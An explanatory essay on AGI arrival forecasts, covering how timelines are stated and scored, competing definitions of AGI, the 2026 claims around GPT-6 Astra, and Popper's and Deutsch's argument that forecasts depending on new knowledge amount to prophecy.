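# Predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and why critics call them prophecy

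## What a dated forecast of AGI says

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people can. A chess program that beats every human player is still a narrow system, because it cannot draft a contract or plan an experiment. Definitions vary in strictness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Other writers require a system to be able to do every task. The first definition is enough to understand what a forecaster claims.

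Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies publish dates for the arrival of AGI, or of some named milestone close to it. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. Two timelines from 2026 differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, the median expert on a standing panel put AGI at 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. The group's dates are not earlier because its target is easier. Its white-collar milestone requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, while the panel's AGI has to beat only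 the 90th percentile of professionals, though it must also be on sale at a tolerable cost.

A third group, followers of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, rejects both dates. They argue that the arrival of AGI depends on knowledge nobody has yet, so any date for it is prophecy, not prediction. Whether "prophecy" is the right word depends partly on what the forecaster has claimed, and timelines come in several forms that are easy to confuse.

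### The forms a timeline takes

The simplest dated forecast is just a year. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes a report on AI every autumn, with a list of forecasts for the next twelve months. The last entry in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It does not define AGI or give a probability, so readers cannot tell whether Benaich thinks AGI is nearly certain to arrive in 2027 or only more likely to arrive then than in any other year.

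Company leaders tend to give a year with a margin. In June 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, said that AGI would come perhaps around 2030, plus or minus a year (InternetUA, *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року*, 2026). By August his estimate was two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026), which means roughly August 2028 to August 2029. Without a probability for the range, readers can't tell how surprised Hassabis would be if AGI came in 2033.

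A forecaster's median date for AGI is the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived, so "my median is 2030" and "50% by 2030" mean the same thing. Both mean that the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2030, or never, as it is to arrive by then. A median of 2030 therefore allows for AGI arriving in 2028 or 2034, while the prediction "AGI in 2030" would be wrong in either case.

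The median date in a forecast of AGI can be a year in which the forecaster thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive. Metaculus is a website that pools probabilities submitted by hundreds of people. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the pooled figures for February 2026 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. That leaves 25 percentage points for the four years from 2030 to 2033, or about six points a year if they are spread evenly. Someone with these views would have a median date of 2033 but would put the odds against AGI arriving that year at about fifteen to one.

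Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the single most likely year, called the mode. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-writers published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that many readers took as a forecast that AGI would come in 2027. In a November 2025 note, which JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting* reproduces, they explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. This is consistent, because a person can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think AGI will probably arrive after it.

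The fullest form of a dated forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over all possible arrival dates. Forecasters usually report a few points from it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. The group's computer model had produced figures of 70% and nearly 90%. Halstead thought these were too confident and lowered them, so even a model-based forecast can include a good deal of personal judgement.

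A forecast in any of these forms can also be conditional. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, Lifland and colleagues had said that all their forecasts from then on would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They conceded that they had been unclear before, because their written materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the group assumed none. Readers of their earlier dates could not have known whether those dates accounted for the risk of government intervention.

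The expert panel's 2050 is conditional too, in a way that a headline easily loses. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It then asked for the year, supposing that this happens, and the answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If one person held all these views, that person's plain chance of AGI by 2050 would be

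0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

and by 2065 it would be 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The date with even odds therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The arithmetic is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same expert.) The condition on the 2027 forecast works in the same direction, since any real chance of a slowdown makes the unconditional date later.

### Scoring a probability

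A percentage in a timeline expresses a credence, which is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people with the same evidence can hold different credences, and no instrument can show which of them is right. Others can, however, compare a forecaster's credences with what later happens.

One comparison concerns calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about one in five happens. Another is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome,

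(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2030 a chance of 20% and another gives it 40%. If AGI arrives in time, the 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, so the bolder forecaster does better. If AGI does not arrive, the scores are 0.04 and 0.16 and the order flips. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens.

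The reason for squaring the gap is that it rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but announces *p* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Shading the number up or down can only make the expected score worse. The plain gap, without the square, lacks this property: under it, someone who believed 40% would do best to announce 0%.

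Neither measure is very informative for a single event. Calibration depends on frequencies, and the frequency of one event is either 0% or 100%. If AGI arrives by 2030, a forecaster who said 40% will have a better Brier score than one who said 20%, but someone who said 100% without any evidence will have a perfect score. Even ten events are too few. When ten independent events each have a true chance of 20%, four or more of them will happen about 12% of the time, so four hits would be poor evidence that the forecaster should have said 40%. With a hundred such events, forty hits would be close to conclusive. Asking about AGI by 2029, by 2030 and by 2031 doesn't provide three independent tests, because one arrival date determines all three answers.

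If one forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 20%, the outcome will provide some evidence about which forecaster was more sensible. AGI's arrival by then would favour the 40% forecast by two to one, while its absence would favour the 20% forecast by only four to three (0.8 against 0.6). Anyone who began with a firm opinion about the two forecasters could reasonably keep it.

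Forecasters can be judged on questions that have already been settled, but Sarma and colleagues warn that such a record may not transfer to AGI. A person can be well calibrated on whether an AI system will reach a given test score next year and badly calibrated on a distant, vaguely defined event. Some published records do not measure calibration at all. The State of AI Report grades 69 past forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48% if only full hits count. That rate would be superb for long shots but poor for near-certainties, and because Benaich attached no probabilities to the forecasts, it cannot show whether they were well calibrated.

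### What critics mean by prophecy

Critics who call timelines prophecy may be making any of three charges, and each can hold where the others fail.

Popper's and Deutsch's followers object that a dated forecast of AGI claims knowledge that nobody can have yet. In their usage, a prediction follows from a good explanation and stated conditions, as the date of an eclipse follows from the laws of motion and the present positions of the sun and moon. A prophecy claims to know something that depends on ideas still to be created. If a forecaster announced a 12% chance of AGI by December 31, 2030, with exact rules for deciding the matter, they would still object that the 12% doesn't follow from any explanation. The objection applies to 2050 as much as to 2027. It may also apply to sceptics who publish dates, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027 in *Six or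 seven predictions for AI 2026*. Marcus can reply that the forecast rests on the known weaknesses of present systems and not on any claim about future ideas. The AI Futures Project can similarly reply that it extrapolates from progress already under way. The dispute therefore largely depends on whether AGI still needs a new idea that more effort along known lines would not supply.

A more modest complaint is that forecasts of AGI are often too vague to test. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, observe that public debates about AI rarely lead to precise, falsifiable forecasts, and they recruited 339 experts to collect some. The forecast "AGI 2027." is a clear example of the problem. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, whose Korean title asks whether anyone will be able to grade that forecast, points out that Benaich's rule is to mark a forecast against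 all of its conditions, and that this one has no definition to mark it against. Forecasters can fix this by adding resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. When the AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, then set out to restate it so that events could prove it true or false.

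A forecast with resolution criteria can still be hard to test. No single outcome refutes a probability between 0 and 1, and a conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition fails. For example, if governments force a slowdown in early 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears that year, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been neither right nor wrong.

Another charge is that dates serve purposes other than informing people. 80,000 Hours notes that the heads of AI companies want to hype their work and raise money, though it adds that they also have the best view of the next generation of systems. Some purposes are not commercial. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their 2027 date that a pause, or at least a deliberate slowing, of frontier AI development was incredibly urgent. Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic ones attract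 funding and talent, which may bring AGI closer, and that pessimistic ones may do the reverse. Similarly, if people heeded the call for a pause, AGI would come later than the forecasters had said.

Who gains from a forecast and what people do once they believe it don't directly show whether its date is correct. A founder who needs investors may still be right about 2029. A critic who objects to a forecast on these grounds needs evidence of those gains and effects, and that evidence can be strong or weak whatever year AGI arrives.

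## What would count as AGI having arrived

Changing only the description of AGI can move its predicted date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question, with 1,714 answers, asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774 answers, asked about full automation of labour, defined as when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

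The two events should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Both questions asked respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or predicted adoption despite the instructions.

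A journalist could therefore use the same survey to report that experts expect human-level AI around mid-century or that they expect it after 2100. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had shown a similar gap of more than sixty years, so it is not an accident of one sample. But many respondents may have had no settled date in mind and worked one out from the wording of the question, so we can't conclude from the gap that the two definitions describe events 69 years apart.

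### Definitions side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute gave the experts who put AGI at 2050, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a more quantitative definition. A system counts as AGI if it is commercially available and outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition compares the system with professionals in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as AI helps people get better at their jobs.

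A system that cannot do physical work could meet LEAP's definition but not HLMI's, which covers every task. A system that drafts excellent contracts at three times a lawyer's price could also meet LEAP's definition but not HLMI's, which requires machines to be cheaper than people. A system that its maker keeps in-house might count as HLMI, but LEAP's definition excludes it until it is on sale. The 90% threshold is also less strict than it looks, because an AI accountant that failed at a tenth of the job would pass even if clients cared most about that tenth.

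Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses a list of tests instead of a general description. It requires "a single unified software system" that can pass all of them. In one test, judges actively try to tell the machine from a person during a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio. Another is assembling a model car from written instructions, so the system needs some ability to control a robot. Manifold uses the same rules for a betting market of the same name. In early December 2026, the pooled estimate of about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters was April 15, 2030.

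Anthony (2020) posed an easier question on the same site, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, with a shorter list of criteria. In October 2025 the Metaculus estimates were October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, more than five years apart. By July 2026 they were September 2027 and November 2030. Readers who see only "Metaculus AGI forecast" in a headline need to know which question it refers to.

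| Milestone | What the system must do | Cost | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than people | 2116 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human labour | 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
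| General AI (Metaculus) | A fixed list of tests | No condition | April 2030 |

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasters. LEAP's target is easier than HLMI in scope and cost, yet its forecast date is three years later. The two groups were made up of different people answering in different years, and they would probably have given different dates even for the same definition.

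Fixed tests are easy to grade, but they can diverge from what people mean by general intelligence. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) reported that the management scholar Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests for weakly general AI as passed, with only a classic Atari game remaining. Few people would say that finishing the game would make a machine generally intelligent. Mollick's three passes also came from three different models (GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5), whereas the rules require a single system to pass all four tests.

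### The claims of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* notes that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Before the release, he had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added that OpenAI's founders had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

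Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he gave no definition. He had previously used at least two. Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI says a lot* (2026) reports that in 2023 Huang expected AI to pass tests approximating normal human intelligence within five years. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a different standard, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now," which would mean that AGI by that standard had arrived six months before Astra.

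OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI, and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, asked the AI evaluation researcher Rebecca Johnson about both. One describes autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson objected that what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation, so the threshold could shift without any change in the machine. The other describes systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with what tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied a stricter standard, that AGI must match all human cognitive abilities, and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. A few such failures would rule out HLMI, but not necessarily AGI on LEAP's definition, which allows failure on a tenth of tasks.

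A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold. It added, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The earliest of the proposed tests is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For that test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

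Astra's results on current benchmarks were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether Astra beats a 90th-percentile professional, because that depends on how the professional would score. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with what another has done. OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem around the same time, but a stronger internal model produced it, and OpenAI used Astra only afterwards, to formalise and verify it.

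The most disputed evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mostly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work. The two scores also come from different reasoning settings, but at the maximum setting Astra still scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness.

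Which of these scores to use for Astra depends on what counts as part of the system. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which would mean Astra is not AGI. But LEAP's definition concerns a commercial product, and customers buy models with memory features attached, which favours the higher score. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If outside software also counts as part of the system, Opus 5 does as well as Astra, the stronger model.

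ARC Prize, which made the benchmark, was not persuaded by Astra's 99.9% score that AGI had arrived. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was efficient, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The foundation had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

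Sceptics can shift the standard too. Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI that divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gives a percentage score. By that measure OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). But Marcus turned to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, several of which Forrester thought closer to superintelligence. Under the bet, success at eight of the ten tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. The charge is only partly fair, because Marcus did not invent the tasks in response to Astra, although having two standards does let a critic fall back on the harder one.

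### Forecasts that are hard to mark wrong

The forecast "AGI 2027." appeared on October 8, 2026, five weeks after Brockman's remark, and its wording allows at least three verdicts. If Brockman was right, AGI had already arrived and the forecast was too late. If HLMI is the standard and the surveyed researchers are right, the forecast is probably two decades too early. A reader could also count some model released in 2027 as AGI and judge the forecast correct.

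The State of AI Report (2026) says that each prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", but its own prediction, "AGI 2027", has a deadline and no threshold. Discussing its past misses, the report adds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". A prediction from the previous year did set thresholds. It said that a major retailer would report more than 5% of online sales from AI agents at the checkout and that spending on AI-agent advertising would reach $5 billion. The State of AI Report marked it a miss because it could establish neither figure, although one start-up founder had reported about $1 billion in annual transactions. Without those thresholds, the growth of agent shopping could have been counted as a hit.

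Lee rates the AGI forecast impossible to grade but also defends it. The choice of definition largely settles the answer, since a strict one puts AGI far off and a loose one lets people say it is already here. Leaving the term open may be more honest than picking whichever definition suits the forecaster. This is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but Benaich could have addressed the problem by naming two or three definitions and giving a probability for each.

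Because there is no agreed test for AGI, LEAP counts it as having arrived once more than half of the panel votes that a system meets the written definition. This gives a clear result even if no one ever tests a system on every office occupation.

The weakness is that panellists then forecast an opinion, which may come earlier or later than the event, so readers can't tell from their answers when they expect AGI itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI is as likely as not by 2040, but that colleagues will need five years of evidence before a majority accepts it. That forecaster should answer LEAP's question with 2045. Another might expect an impressive product to convince the panel too early, and so give a date before AGI exists.

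An earlier LEAP question asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the state of AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that such a share is not a probability. If everyone is 51% confident that a scenario will come true, and the evidence in 2030 is plain, nearly all panellists or nearly none will choose it, so a forecast that 51% will do so matches neither outcome. The institute later reworded its account of those results. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority, but the answers still predict a vote rather than the arrival of AGI itself.

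OpenAI and Microsoft once tied a contract to a similar procedure. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026, according to a history of the clause by the software developer Simon Willison.

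### When a vague date is still useful

People often make sensible decisions using vague terms. A government deciding whether to prepare for the automation of office work in the 2030s does not need to know whether AI will handle 85% or 90% of an accountant's tasks. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" and preferred to speak of a continuous ramp. If capabilities do rise gradually, any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a rough date may be nearly as useful to a planner as an exact one.

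This defence works when the plausible definitions give dates that lead to the same decision. People can usually ignore the difference between April 2030 and November 2030. The gap between 2047 and 2116 matters more, because a person aged thirty in 2023 would be in mid-career at the first date and almost certainly dead by the second.

Forecasters can also avoid the word AGI and predict something narrower. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest time horizon any model would reach on software tasks by the end of the year, at 80% success. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos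 model. That was about twice the record when the survey opened, 1.5 hours, and slightly below the experts' year-end forecast. Readers could begin to check the forecast within weeks.

Narrow milestones still depend on good measurements. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI's speed-up of software research was behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up had been at the start. Narrow milestones also cover only some of the abilities AGI would need. A model that completes eight-hour programming tasks may be no use to a surgeon, so anyone who infers a date for AGI from it has to say what else machines must learn to do and how long that will take.

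## The argument that new knowledge cannot be foretold

To get from a narrow milestone to a date for AGI, a forecaster must estimate how long the remaining work will take. Followers of Popper and Deutsch reply that nobody can estimate this if the remaining work includes discoveries. Popper set out the argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was writing about society, not technology, and arguing against what he called historicism, the belief that societies develop according to laws and that anyone who knows the laws can foresee what comes next. He found this belief in Marx and many others.

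McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from the preface in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
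5. Therefore historicism fails, because it needs such a theory.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who reasoned from the knowledge of his day that a growing population would soon face mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Marx, by publishing a theory of how capitalism would collapse, gave capitalists the chance to read it and change their ways, so the theory was itself new knowledge that his forecast had left out.

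Popper thought the second step nearly obvious. If human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who anticipated it would know it today. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the preface, points out that Popper did not regard this as a logical proof. He said he had one elsewhere, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. He concluded there that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that tried on Monday to work out everything it would have worked out by Friday would have to go through the same steps, plus extra ones to make the forecast. It would finish on Friday at the earliest, when the results would no longer be in the future. Popper held that the same applies to a society of predictors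 who exchange their results.

McDonough traces Popper's confidence in the second step to a broader belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, and that even clocks may be a little cloudy. The proof about predictors doesn't need that belief, because even a calculating machine, which is about as clocklike as anything can be, cannot predict its own future results.

### Conditional predictions and prophecies

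Popper thought some forecasting was possible. He wrote in the preface that his argument applied to historical developments only so far as they "may be influenced by the growth of our knowledge". Economists could still test their theories by predicting that certain developments would take place under certain conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that natural science mostly yields conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Popper called an unconditional statement that Y will take place a prophecy, and he accepted that astronomers make sound ones about eclipses. They combine conditional predictions from the laws of motion with the observation that the required conditions hold. This method works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", as the solar system nearly is and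 modern society is not.

Deutsch, by contrast, calls the forecast of an eclipse a prediction. This difference in wording hardly matters for AGI, because critics object in both cases that no explanation yields the date of its arrival.

Adding a condition to a forecast does not automatically meet the complaint. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown, but no known law implies that an invention will follow from that condition. A forecaster would come closer to what Popper had in mind by saying, for example, "If present methods are enough, and computing power grows as planned, AI will reach this level by 2030". Others could then test the link between computing power and ability, and argue separately about whether present methods are enough.

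### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures as a student in London, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In *After Virtue* (1981) he gave the argument its best-known illustration. In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes with dismay that nobody is going to invent the wheel now, because describing it was inventing it.

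MacIntyre argued that no one can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because predicting it requires saying what the concept is, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. His conclusion does not apply to every improvement in technology.

The story depends on how the forecaster phrases the prediction. If the first speaker had said that within ten years somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that now takes four, the other would have understood, and neither would have invented anything. Most forecasts of AGI are of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for instance, doesn't specify how the system works.

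### Deutsch's version

Deutsch extended the argument to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a chapter that Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook* quotes at length. The astronomer Martin Rees had given civilisation a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century and compared the risks of new technology to Russian roulette. Deutsch objected that a player of Russian roulette knows the possible outcomes and the chance of each, and that nothing the player thinks can change them. The fate of civilisation, he argued, depends on what people think and do, including ideas that nobody has had yet. He concluded that no "good explanation can predict the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events.

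Most of Deutsch's examples involve people who could not have listed the possibilities, let alone weighed them. People in 1900 had no conception of the internet or nuclear power, so they did not think either was unlikely. In Walker's podcast interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch extended the energy example by imagining that someone in 1900 had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming. That person might have concluded that fossil fuels would fade by mid-century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. The forecast would still have failed, because nobody in 1900 could have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

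In his review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Michael Berry (2011) picked out an everyday example. In the 1970s a friend of Deutsch's argued that colour television would split society, because its red phosphor needed the rare element europium and only some people would be able to afford it. The friend had not imagined screens that work in other ways, such as liquid-crystal displays.

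Deutsch does allow some probabilities about the future. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they have a good explanation of how such rocks move. What he rejects is a number with no such explanation behind it. (He also rejects the practice of measuring belief by numbers at all, which is a separate argument.)

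Deutsch's most striking example is Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. Deutsch comments that Michelson would not have listed an expanding universe even as a remote possibility, because he had never thought of one. That is surely right, but the question was whether any discovery would overturn the accepted laws, and a physicist could have thought this fairly likely without any idea of what the discovery would be. Michelson's remark is therefore good evidence that experts can be badly overconfident about future knowledge, but weaker evidence that no better estimate was available.

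### The argument applied to AGI

Applied to AGI, the argument needs four premises:

1. AGI depends on knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. Nobody can know the content of that knowledge before someone creates it.
3. If nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, nobody can know when it will come.
4. The date of AGI depends heavily on the date of that discovery.

It follows that nobody can know when AGI will arrive. Deutsch's version changes "know when it will come" in the third premise to "know how likely it is to come by a given date". Neither Popper nor Deutsch lists the third premise separately, but without it the argument shows only that nobody can describe the missing knowledge, and few forecasters claim they can.

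The first premise, that AGI requires new knowledge, is true if "knowledge" is taken loosely, since every large engineering project produces some, such as test results and the causes of faults. But on that reading the argument would also rule out predicting when a new airliner will be finished, and airlines order aircraft years ahead with reasonable success. The argument counts against AGI timelines in particular only if the premise means that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, not just more work along known lines. Deutsch believes that it does, while the AI Futures Project assumes that few such breakthroughs are still needed.

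### Whether the second premise is more than a definition

David Gordon argues in *Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, that Popper made the unpredictability of knowledge true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, logic alone can't show that anything important is left to discover.

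Popper's followers can answer that the past is full of discoveries nobody expected and that it would be rash to assume they have stopped. Gordon agrees and would bet on it, but says that the claim then rests on a conjecture about the world and no longer on logic. The answer is also slightly awkward for Popper's followers, because Popper denied that past events can justify beliefs about the future. They have to present it as a bold guess that has survived criticism so far. No proof about predictors can therefore establish that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet. Anyone who thinks it does has to argue from what present systems can and cannot do.

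Gordon also mentions, without relying on it, other critics' reply that some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* gives a later example. The American science administrator Vannevar Bush anticipated the personal computer, hypertext and search engines when he described an imaginary machine called the "memex". Flying machines are the most familiar case. People knew for centuries what one would have to do, and Leonardo da Vinci drew several.

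These cases show that people can describe an invention by its function long before anyone knows how it will work. People have already described AGI in this way, whereas nobody in 1900 had imagined the internet. But Leonardo died almost four centuries before the Wright brothers flew, and he could not have worked out from his drawings how long powered flight would take. A Popperian can therefore accept all such examples and still deny that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

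### Foreseeing the date without the solution

The third premise, which links the content of a discovery to its date, is false as a general rule. Suppose someone sets a computer to find digits of π beyond the current record. In March they can predict, with good reason, that the program will finish in June, even though they don't know what the digits will be. Popper's proof about predictors rules out stating the digits in advance, but it doesn't rule out predicting the date.

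The obvious reply is that computing the digits of π takes only patience because the method is known, while no known method produces a new idea. The reply is fair, and it limits the premise to discoveries that take creativity. It also means that a forecast can be partly sound if only some of the remaining work follows a known method.

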